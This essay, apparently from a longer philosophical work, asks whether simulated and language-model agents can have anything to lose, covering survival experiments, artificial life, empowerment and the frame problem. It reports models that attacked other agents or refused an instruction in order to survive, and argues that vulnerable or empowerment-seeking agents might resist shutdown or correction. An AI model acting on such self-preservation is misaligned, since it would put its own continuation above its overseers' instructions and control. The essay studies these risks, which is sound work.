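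The two tests don't point to a single instinct, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly avoided the poison, never attacked, and gave away energy in 83.3% of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. Newer models may also behave differently. GPT-4o's drop from 83.3% to 16.7% after one added sentence suggests that it was continuing the kind of story it had been given. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

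Even if the behaviour were consistent, it wouldn't show that the agents had something to lose, since a model could portray hunger convincingly without being hungry, as a novelist can. An agent's energy was a number in the text that the model received at each step. The results list one model per trial, so the attacker and its victim apparently ran on the same network, which didn't change when either agent died.

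*OpenLife* (2026) describes six longer-running language-model agents with no assigned tasks. Each model call reduces an agent's energy budget, and running out counts as "operational death". The agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy, and each could change how often it woke up. People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for.

That help isn't a good reason to deny that the agents have something at stake, since infants and hospital patients also depend on other people. A better reason is that a bacterium uses energy to rebuild itself, whereas an *OpenLife* agent spends its budget on further calls to a model that it didn't build and doesn't repair.

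### Simulated chemistry

Other researchers have simulated self-production. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published *Autopoiesis*, which described a computer model of a minimal cell. Substrate particles move around a grid that contains a catalyst. Two substrate particles near the catalyst combine into a link. Links join into chains, and sometimes a chain closes around the catalyst to form a membrane. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and loose links can't. Links decay at random, which leaves holes in the membrane, but new links formed inside can drift into a hole and repair it.

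This comes closer to the hard problem than any agent with an energy score, because the programmers wrote rules for particles and the cell formed itself. It still falls short because the program supplies the catalyst, which no process in the model makes. The cell also isn't adaptive, since it produces links in the same way whether its membrane is intact or falling apart. When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model for *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* (1997), they found that the published version had left out a rule that stops loose links from bonding to each other near the membrane. Without that rule, too few links remain free to repair the membrane.

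Randall Beer, who built the agent that catches circles, studied an even simpler pattern, the glider in John Conway's *Game of Life*. The game runs on a grid, where a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live squares that recreates its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. As in a living cell, its parts keep changing and only the process that remakes the pattern persists. Beer worked out which changes in the neighbouring squares a glider survives and which destroy it. But a glider does nothing to avoid a block in its path.

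In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo added the missing regulation. The output of their simulated bacterium's metabolism sets how often it tumbles, so it keeps swimming while its metabolism is doing well and changes direction when it isn't. It therefore moves towards whatever its metabolism can use and away from chemicals that hinder it, without a sensor for any particular food. This resembles the experiments in which real bacteria stopped pursuing a chemical once they could no longer metabolise it. Of these simulations, this one fits Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity best, because the metabolism that needs the food also determines what counts as food. But the metabolism doesn't have to produce the cell's body or its ability to swim, because the program supplies both.

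Margaret Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) argues that no simulated creature really metabolises. She distinguishes three senses of the word. In the weakest, metabolism is just using energy, which any running program does because its computer draws power. In a stricter sense, an individual collects, stores and spends its own energy, as a robot that finds its own charging point might. In the strictest, it also uses that energy to build and maintain its own body through many interlocking processes. Simulated creatures satisfy only the weakest sense.

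The 1974 model illustrates Boden's point. Repairing the simulated membrane takes no energy from the simulated cell, and the computer uses about as much electricity whether the membrane holds or falls apart. Her point resembles Searle's remark that simulated storms leave people dry, but it doesn't depend on his view of understanding.

However, her conclusion is about what is alive. It implies that simulated creatures have no stakes only if stakes require life. Froese and Ziemke don't assume this outright. They set aside whether metabolism is the only way for a system to exist by its own activity, and they report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous.

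### If an episode restarts, what died?

When DreamerV3's *Minecraft* character dies, its inventory disappears and the agent's memory of that episode is reset. The network's weights survive, along with a recording of the fatal mistake that the network can learn from. A bacterium can't learn from a fatal mistake, because the organism that would do the learning is the one that died.

Training makes this separation hard to avoid, because an agent usually has to fail many times before it learns to succeed. If a failed agent were gone for good, some other process would have to pass on the lesson, as evolution does for animals. In the experiment *aRtificiaL Death*, agents died irreversibly but passed records of their experience to new agents.

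Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, directly tested what happens when damage doesn't last. Their agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each round, a scripted partner makes a polite or a businesslike request. The agent can say nothing, refuse and plead for protection, answer and plead, or answer and propose an exchange. If the partner agrees to protect it, the agent avoids the damage that time would otherwise do. That damage grows as the agent weakens. A silent, unprotected round removes about 4 points at full health, 6 at half health and nearly 8 close to death. The agent knows how its body declines, but has to learn which words get protection from which partner.

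After 60 rounds, Chen and Chen copied each of 200 agents into three versions: one that kept accumulating damage, one whose health the program restored after every round, and one that took no damage. They then forced each agent to give either the answer that suited its partner or one that didn't. The suitable answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in every version. In the two versions with damage, it also immediately raised the agent's expected remaining life by about 0.3 rounds. The agent kept this gain in the next round if damage accumulated, but the gain fell to exactly zero if the program restored its health.

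That zero follows from the design, because the program had just restored the agents' health. Their choices are more informative. Agents with lasting damage changed their behaviour slightly more as their health fell, by 0.016 on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (completely different choices). In a test of up to 40 rounds, they survived about 1.3 rounds longer with a policy that took account of the partner and the wording than with one that ignored both. A second group of 200 gave similar results. The agents whose health never mattered still used what they had learned about their partners to earn an external score, so mortality wasn't necessary for choosing words well.

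Chen and Chen count their agent as precarious because its condition can fail, partly through its own actions, and affects what it does later. But every agent in the experiment had copies with the same health and history, so one copy could die while another carried on. Researchers can also start the same life again from the saved file.

An agent with a backup may still have something at stake. Bacteria divide into near-identical cells, and each can still starve. Biologists can also freeze bacteria and revive them years later, so being able to stop and restart a cell doesn't show that it has nothing to lose while it is active.

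A bacterium's own activity makes it one individual, separate from its twin. Chen and Chen's agent is a separate individual only because a program keeps its data apart from other copies, and it would remain one even if it did nothing. Resets and copies are symptoms of the agent not producing itself, so banning them and deleting every backup would make its death final without changing that. Someone who thinks a continuous history is enough to make an individual could disagree and say that an agent with 60 rounds of its own experience and no backup would have something to lose.

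### Bodies that wear out

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, treat embodiment as a matter of degree. They consider an agent embodied to the extent that its sensors, its policy and its actuators (the parts that carry out its actions) belong to the environment and can be changed by it. Even an ordinary simulated agent has what they call a formal level of embodiment, because rewards from its environment change its policy. But the environment can't change most of the agent. For example, nothing in *Minecraft* can blur DreamerV3's input or remove one of its commands.

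They suggest removing this insulation one part at a time:

- Sensors could become noisier as damage accumulates, or their resolution could depend on how much energy the agent has.
- Motors could weaken, and joints could fail.
- Injury could alter the policy's connections directly, and fatigue could disturb them temporarily.
- The world model could lose memories or develop systematic errors when the agent meets a simulated toxin.

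An agent like this needs a different kind of world model from DreamerV3's, which predicts whether an episode will continue but doesn't have to predict whether the agent's camera or policy will still work in an hour. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an embodied agent's model must track the state of the agent's parts and how far to trust its own predictions.

They also distinguish real terminal states from the usual end of an episode. They define a terminal state as one that the agent can't leave, whatever it does, and from which no outside reset removes it. Actions that don't lead to a terminal state can still be more or less irreversible. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is harder to undo than taking off its lid.

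This proposal goes well beyond an energy counter. Chen and Chen's agent has the same four actions at 1 point of health as at 350, and it judges them equally well. Degradable parts would make an agent vulnerable in the sense defined in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, where "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". An agent with failing sensors would have trouble finding the food it needs to repair them, so its vision could get even worse. If it also had to keep repairing its policy, its actions would help sustain the process that produces them.

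An agent would still not meet Froese and Ziemke's principle about self-production if the rest of the program ran the repairs. It might meet the principle if its parts maintained one another and the program supplied only the physics. Christov-Moore and colleagues present an argument and a list of options but haven't built such an agent.

Their larger claim is that vulnerable agents will come to care for others, because each agent's future depends on those around it. The best evidence they cite doesn't fully support this. In simulations where two agents both had to keep their internal states in balance, vulnerability gave each agent a reason to look after itself. But an agent that could observe its partner's need helped only when the researchers made the partner's shortfall part of its own drive.

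Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent might accept correction because it shares priorities with people. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible damage to be careful about drastic actions. These are predictions, whereas the models that refused to cross the poison zone are a mild example of the risk conceded above, since they put staying alive ahead of an instruction.

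Designers could reduce the danger by saving the agent's state before switching it off, so that shutdown would be more like sleep than death. But if the agent learned that it could rely on being restored, it would lose the stakes its designers wanted to give it and have less reason to look after itself.

### Habits instead of metabolism

Some enactivists think a system can have something to lose without metabolising. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo suggests that roboticists look to habits. A habit is a pattern of sensing and acting that gets stronger with use and fades without it, so it helps to produce itself and is precarious. Varela's general definition of autonomy already covers networks other than metabolism, including the nervous system.

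Habits could also explain why people care about many things that have little to do with staying alive. A cyclist corrects a wobble to keep riding, even when a fall would do her no harm. Smokers go to great lengths to preserve a habit that damages their bodies, so the habit seems to have standards of its own that conflict with those of metabolism.

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) argue that sensorimotor autonomy, meaning stable patterns of interaction that sustain themselves, can ground the values and goals an agent needs to find its surroundings meaningful. They also ask whether the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how systems persist by staying within the states they expect, can model this. Critics say that the theory leaves out how a system's history shapes it, and that it can't capture the difference between acting on the world and merely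 being connected to it. Kiverstein and his colleagues reply that it is too early to call the two approaches incompatible.

For a habit to give an agent something to lose, it needs some regulation as well as repetition, because too many things sustain themselves by repetition. A river deepens its channel, which draws in more water, and the channel silts up if the flow stops, but nobody thinks a river has anything to lose. Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity would rule it out, because a river doesn't register that its channel is filling and act to prevent it.

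Another objection is that habits may matter only because they belong to a living creature. A pianist who stops practising loses her technique, and she minds because of everything else in her life. If there were only the habit, it isn't clear who would mind losing it. Enactivists can answer that habits support one another, as walking supports shopping and shopping supports cooking, and that a large enough network of them might amount to an agent. The agent's identity would then be a product of its own activity, as Froese and Ziemke require, but at the level of behaviour instead of chemistry.

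Habits have one advantage over metabolism as something a simulated agent could lose. Simulated sugar doesn't feed anything, but the agent's controller really runs on the computer. If its connections weaken when unused, the computer has lost a real pattern of control, so Boden's argument doesn't obviously apply to habits. Copies are still a problem, because a saved file could restore the habit at any time. A person has no such file, although much of the skill of riding a bicycle usually survives twenty years without practice.

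DreamerV3 and the virtual rodent don't have habits in this sense, because their weights stay the same after training whether or not anyone uses them. Making unused connections fade would be easy. Egbert and Barandiaran did something similar in *Modeling Habits as Self-Sustaining Patterns of Sensorimotor Behavior* (2014), simulating a robot whose controller strengthens the sequences of sensing and moving that it repeats and lets others decay.

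Showing that an agent protects its habits would be harder. Researchers could let an agent settle into a routine, then change its surroundings until the routine began to break down, without rewarding the agent for restoring it. If the agent sought out places where the routine still worked, it would be regulating itself to stay within a limit that its own activity had created. A programmer would still have written the rule for how its connections strengthen and fade, much as evolution supplied the corresponding rules in animals.

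## Does a designer-built world decide in advance what matters to the agent?

An agent with something to lose still has to notice what threatens it. A robot cooking an omelette in someone's kitchen can detect thousands of things, most of which don't matter, such as the colour of the tiles. The temperature of the pan does matter. A ringing phone usually doesn't, but it does if the caller is a guest calling to say she is allergic to eggs. A cloth on the worktop matters if it is next to the flame.

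If programmers write a rule that a robot should attend to the pan, the eggs and the burner while cooking, the robot must still recognise that it is in a cooking situation and know when something else, such as smoke from the toaster, should take priority. Programmers could add rules for these cases, but the robot would also have to know when those rules apply. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) quotes Dreyfus's example of a program that looks for a face in a picture. To pick out two dots as eyes, the program must already take the picture to be of a face. To recognise the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows, which it can do only if it expects faces in that sort of scene. It must also recognise the scene by its relevant features, so each context depends on a wider one.

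The robot also can't retrieve everything it knows and check each item for relevance, because the checking would never end. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Shortcuts help only if they skip only what is irrelevant. A robot that ignores everything more than a metre from the stove has much less to check, but it would miss a smoke alarm on the other side of the room.

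Wheeler calls this whole difficulty the "frame problem", which is wider than Brooks's worry about what happens to a cup when a robot pushes the desk. He divides it into two parts. The robot has to act fluently within a context, for example by turning the omelette before it burns. It also has to notice when the context changes, as when cooking turns into an emergency or a birthday party, even though nobody can list all the contexts that might arise.

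Wheeler thinks special-purpose links between sensing and acting can handle the problem within a context. One such link closed the robot Herbert's hand when something broke a beam between its fingers. It did not have to filter out the colour of the desk because it received no information about colour. For the problem between contexts, Wheeler looks to systems whose parts influence one another so continuously that no part has a fixed job. He describes the kind of machine to look for but not how to build one, and Dreyfus objected that Wheeler still left too much room for internal representations.

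### What the designer settles

According to Wheeler, many theorists think AI researchers mostly avoided the frame problem by working in closed worlds. Such a world has few contexts, and its designer can identify everything that could matter in each. A simulated kitchen is usually a closed world, because someone has to make the following choices before an agent can learn anything in it.

| Designer's choice | In a simulated kitchen | What it rules out |
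|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pan, eggs, stove, plate | A phone call about an allergy |
| Sensors | Camera and joint angles | The smell of gas |
| Actions | Move, grip, turn a knob | Opening a window |
| Reward | 1 for a cooked omelette | Caring whether the guest can eat it |

The objection is that the designer, in making these choices, has already done much of the selecting that a mind is supposed to do. Domain randomisation varies the pan's weight and the friction of its handle, which prepares the robot for many kitchens, but it doesn't add events the designer left out, such as a phone ringing.

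Agents in closed worlds still learn what matters in a limited sense: they learn which of the available features help earn a reward that someone else defined. Nobody told MuZero which features of a Go board to keep in its hidden state, for example, and it found useful ones by itself. This resembles Wheeler's problem within a context, but the designer has removed most of the problem between contexts.

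### Is relevance beyond computation?

Some critics think a better simulator could not help. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, doubt that deep neural networks or cognitive robots address the basic problem of how things can matter to the system itself. They agree with other enactivists that things matter to living beings because those beings' existence is precarious, but they don't think precariousness is enough to solve the problem. They argue that if fixed rules determine everything a system does, whether something matters to the system can't affect what happens. They conclude that some events in nature must be undetermined.

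Froese and Taguchi also suggest a test in which an animal would have to pass through one of two identical slits in a wall. They predict that no amount of knowledge about the animal would let anyone predict its choice on each trial. Reviewers of *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* objected that an artificial agent could make decisions using quantum randomness and still grasp nothing, and Froese and Taguchi agreed that openness isn't sufficient. Reviewers also objected that someone might be unable to act differently and still know why she acts. Froese and Taguchi replied that she would then not be acting at all, and would be more like a swimmer moved by waves.

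This comparison doesn't fit a cook who leaves the kitchen because she smells gas. Waves push a swimmer whether or not she understands them, but the smell makes the cook leave only because she knows what it means, even if her leaving was inevitable. The argument also doesn't single out designer-built worlds. An engineer could connect a simulator to a source of physical randomness, but that wouldn't make the eggs matter any more to the robot.

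Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms find what is relevant. They distinguish small worlds, where every problem has a precise statement, from large worlds, where cues are scarce and ambiguous. Organisms live in a large world, and algorithms live in the small world that their code defines. The argument runs roughly as follows:

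1. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter in a situation.
2. Relevant features have no property in common by which a program could recognise them in every situation.
3. Treating relevance as an optimisation problem requires a set of options to search, and choosing that set is another problem of the same kind.
4. An algorithm always works within a frame that a programmer supplied, directly or indirectly.
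5. Organisms do find what is relevant, so they must be doing something other than running an algorithm.

The first two premises are plausible, but they only show that there can be no complete theory of relevance. Organisms don't have one either. Jaeger and colleagues call them "limited beings", and many animals make mistakes about what matters, as a moth does when it circles a lamp. A program would only have to do as well as an animal.

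The regress in the third premise stops if a system at some point simply reacts, without first choosing how to frame the situation. Living things presumably do this, and trained networks can too. A current language model will normally answer that smoke in a kitchen matters more than the omelette, without anyone having to write a rule for it. Dreyfus's argument was much stronger against programs that had to look up each rule.

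Jaeger and colleagues can reply that the training data supplied the frame. They say algorithms can't solve problems their rules don't encode "explicitly or implicitly". But the word "implicitly" makes this claim hard to test. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unstated rules and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and a critic could say its training had implicitly encoded them. One could equally say that evolution implicitly encoded whatever an animal manages to do.

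Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some truths unproved. The comparison suggests that a formal description of the world might be incomplete too, but not that organisms are free of this limit. They rely more on the circular organisation of living things, whose goals, actions and opportunities keep reshaping one another. Here they draw on the biologist Robert Rosen, who thought such circularity could not be computed. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart disputed this in 2009 by publishing a computable version of the circularity Rosen described.

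Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can mimic the process, so their argument leaves open how well a robot might behave. On their view, a robot could turn off the gas every time and still not have found the gas relevant, because something can be relevant to an agent only if some outcomes are good or bad for that agent. The robot may know that gas is dangerous to the family even if nothing in the kitchen is dangerous to the robot. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether cells compute.

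### Generating millions of tasks

If the problem is that a designer fixes one small world, a program could generate a huge number of worlds instead. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D playground. Its software combined landscapes, objects and other players, and built goals from simple relations, such as holding a cube or being near a yellow sphere. Another part of the system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for each agent.

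In 200 billion steps of training, an agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. It then earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had trained on. On unfamiliar tasks, agents often moved objects around until they reached an arrangement that earned a reward. The 2023 successor, AdA, had to discover hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. It adapted to tasks it had not trained on about as fast as people did.

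These agents had to find out what mattered in each game, but the range of possible games was fixed. A generator with 20 objects and five relations, for example, can produce 1,900 simple goals, such as "the red cube is near the blue ball", and more than a billion combinations of three goals, but none that involve a smell, a promise or an allergy.

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) calls such results impressive, but notes that the tasks are fairly short and mostly belong to a fixed class of environment. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) observes that nobody expects an agent that has learned Go to generalise to backgammon. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where each game has its own rules, make it look less unreasonable to expect such generalisation, but all the games still use the same kind of grid.

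Video world models offer more varied scenes, because a designer only has to describe them. In November 2025, DeepMind put its SIMA 2 agent into scenes generated by Genie 3, and reported that the agent could find its bearings and follow instructions in places it had never seen. SIMA 2 could also practise in such scenes, with a Gemini model proposing the tasks and estimating the reward, so no human had to design each task. However, Gemini's criteria for a worthwhile task come from what people have written, and SIMA 2's ability to cope in a new scene comes largely from the same source. An agent trained this way might well learn to treat phones as important because people do.

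### Keeping options open

Another reply is to drop the external reward, so that the agent values something about its own situation. One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent could influence what it will sense next. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, treat the agent's body as a communication channel that carries information from its actions to its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

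empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ ∣ A) ]

A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses next, and H is uncertainty in bits. The "max" means the calculation uses the mixture of actions, p(a), that gives the largest result. If every action has a predictable effect, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart.

Suppose a robot on a grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. On open floor, its five actions lead to five different cells. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave it in place, so it can reach only three cells.

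| Position | Outcomes after one step | Empowerment | Outcomes after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Locked in a one-cell box | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, the result depends on how often the robot chooses each action. If it chose its five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and the result would be only 1.37 bits. Empowerment is the maximum, 1.58 bits, which the robot reaches by making the three outcomes equally likely. Empowerment also depends on what the robot can sense. If it can't tell where it is, its empowerment is zero even on open floor.

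A robot that seeks high empowerment will leave corners and avoid places where it might get stuck, even without a reward for doing so. It also has a reason to keep its battery charged. Guckelsberger and Salge cite a 2014 simulation in which such agents survived severe energy shortages without any explicit definition of death.

They argue that empowerment can satisfy both of Froese and Ziemke's design principles, self-generated identity and regulation. The limit on survival is zero empowerment, where the agent can no longer do anything to recover. An agent that compares states by their empowerment can tell whether it is getting closer to that limit. For example, it might keep to the middle of a narrow bridge on a windy day, because being blown off would leave it unable to act. This satisfies the regulation principle well, and better than an energy target that a programmer picked.

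Guckelsberger and Salge's case on identity is weaker. They argue that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep it there, and they compare this to a cell's self-production. But a security camera that can turn on its mount also has empowerment above zero, for years, without doing anything to keep itself in existence. They concede that maximising empowerment can't by itself make an agent's existence precarious. They also assume a boundary between the agent and its world, whereas a cell has to produce its own.

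Empowerment reduces the designer's role, since nobody has to say which objects are valuable. But the amount of empowerment, measured in bits, depends on the sensors and actions the designer supplies. A control panel that lets the robot set ten lights to any combination in one action offers 1,024 distinguishable outcomes, or 10 bits. The robot might prefer the panel to a smoking pan unless it can predict that a fire would reduce its future options. That prediction requires a model of its world, or a network trained to behave as if it had one. Guckelsberger and Salge also note that switching a robot off reduces its empowerment to zero, so a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to prevent this.

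Alexander Klyubin and his colleagues also used empowerment to evolve an agent's sensors and actuators. This further reduces the designer's influence, but the designer still chooses the surroundings. Curiosity has the same limitation. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes the long-standing idea that rewarding an agent for its world model's errors can lead to open-ended discovery if the range of environments is rich enough. A robot rewarded this way in a simulated kitchen will eventually run out of things to learn.

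### Did evolution decide for animals?

A defender of simulation can point out that animals don't choose what matters to them from scratch either. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large moving ones because natural selection gave them eyes and a nervous system that sort the world this way, much as a designer gives a robot its sensors and reward. If flies can still matter to toads, it is unclear why a designer's choices should stop things from mattering to a robot.

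This reply answers the simplest version of the objection, that a concern can't be an agent's own if it came from outside. Everyone's first concerns came from outside, so an enactivist has to point to some other difference between evolution and a designer.

Unlike a designer, evolution has no purpose of its own for the toad to serve. Flies matter to the toad because it would starve without food, whereas the omelette matters to the people who wrote the reward. This difference again comes from what the agent stands to lose. A robot that had to eat omelettes to keep running would be closer to the toad, whoever had built it.

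Another difference is that evolution keeps changing what can matter to an organism. Lehman and colleagues point out that it can revise any part of an organism, including its senses and the way it learns, while a reinforcement learning agent usually has to keep the sensors and actions it was given. Organisms also change one another's surroundings, as when tall trees created a new opportunity for giraffes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related point, that evolution's search for novelty produces new objectives as well as new ways of meeting old ones.

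But this is true of lineages over many generations. An individual toad can't grow a new sense when its pond changes. If relevance required this kind of openness, it isn't obvious that anything would be relevant to a single bacterium. People come closer to having it because they can learn to care about chess or opera within a lifetime, and that may be a better standard for an artificial agent than evolution.

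### Worlds learned from recordings

Learned world models seem to escape part of the objection because they can include details that no designer considered. A programmer who builds a simulated kitchen includes a dripping tap only if she thinks of it, but someone who films a real kitchen may record the tap without noticing it. A model trained on that film may then learn to generate drips.

But people still decided where to point the camera and when to stop filming, and they film birthday cakes more often than the backs of fridges. The bias towards right-handed actions in vision-language models probably has a similar origin. A camera also leaves out weight, heat and smell, just as a simulator does if its programmer doesn't include them.

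Genie's developers allowed it only eight action codes, Genie 3 offers mostly navigation, and Dreamer 4's developers chose the 20 subtasks that earned rewards. The designers of these systems no longer specify each object, but they still choose the experience, the controls and usually the goal.

People choose what to record, and that selection may even be useful. Their footage reflects what they find important, and a household robot should share many of those priorities. Enactivists would say the robot has only inherited these priorities and nothing matters to the robot itself, but inherited priorities may be exactly what a person needs for safe help in the kitchen.

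### Events that nobody anticipated

Lehman and colleagues discuss a more practical limitation, building on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. A robot that doesn't know how slippery the next plate will be faces a risk if its designers know the likely range. Knightian uncertainty concerns events that nobody has thought of, so nobody has given them a probability.

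Domain randomisation can't prepare an agent for such events, because a situation with zero probability contributes nothing to the average reward that training maximises. The agent may still behave sensibly in such a situation, but only because of how its network happens to generalise.

Lehman and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that has learned from many examples to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then meets a new species that looks like a mixture of edible ones. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for eating an edible mushroom and loses 100 for eating a deadly one. Eating raises its expected score if the chance that the mushroom is edible exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. If the agent's network puts that chance at 99.5%, the agent eats. But the network learned its estimates from known species, and they may not hold for a new one.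 A cautious forager would leave the mushroom alone because it is new.

A designer could train this caution by adding unfamiliar mushrooms to the simulation, some of them poisonous. The agent might then learn to distrust anything new, which would help with mushrooms that nobody had simulated. Lehman and colleagues say that training on many tasks usually doesn't teach this, because an agent that has seen enough tasks from a fixed distribution only has to identify which familiar kind it faces and apply a solution it already knows. They also note that an agent can recognise a situation as new without knowing how to respond. For example, it should avoid an unknown mushroom but shouldn't ignore an unknown alarm.

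They contrast two strategies. Most machine learning collects and imagines as many problems as possible, trains one policy on them and then deploys it. Evolution keeps producing different organisms, and unforeseen events remove the ones that can't cope. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in the 1980s, in the ballast tanks of ships, and spread quickly, though nothing had prepared them for those lakes in particular. This example is somewhat selective, because people notice the species that thrive in a new place more than the ones that die there. Evolution also achieves its robustness through a great many deaths, and a manufacturer of kitchen robots can't accept losses on that scale.

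The strongest counterargument is that one can give a probability to anything. Milton Friedman thought economists could treat people as if they did, and an engineer could reserve a small share of probability for "something else". But the engineer still wouldn't know what to do when something else happened. Reserving that probability does suggest modest precautions, such as Lehman and colleagues' example of an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route requires. Large models trained on very varied data may also cope with more surprises than these arguments suggest. Lehman and colleagues accept that the failures of current models keep changing, and their example of a self-driving car trained only in the United States and sent to Britain would not be decisive, because developers know that British roads exist and can film them.

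A bounded world can still surprise its designer or the agents in it. Karl Sims didn't expect his simulated swimmers to exploit errors in the physics, and players in XLand can surprise one another. But these surprises come from new combinations of what the rules already contain. A simulated kitchen whose rules leave out chemistry and guests will never fill with gas or have a guest with an allergy, however long it runs.

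A real kitchen isn't limited to what a designer included, but putting the robot in one isn't enough. If its sensors can't register gas and its weights never change, it will miss a gas leak there just as it would in a simulation. To learn that something new matters, the robot would need surroundings where the new thing can occur, a way to detect it or its effects, and the ability to change what it attends to afterwards.
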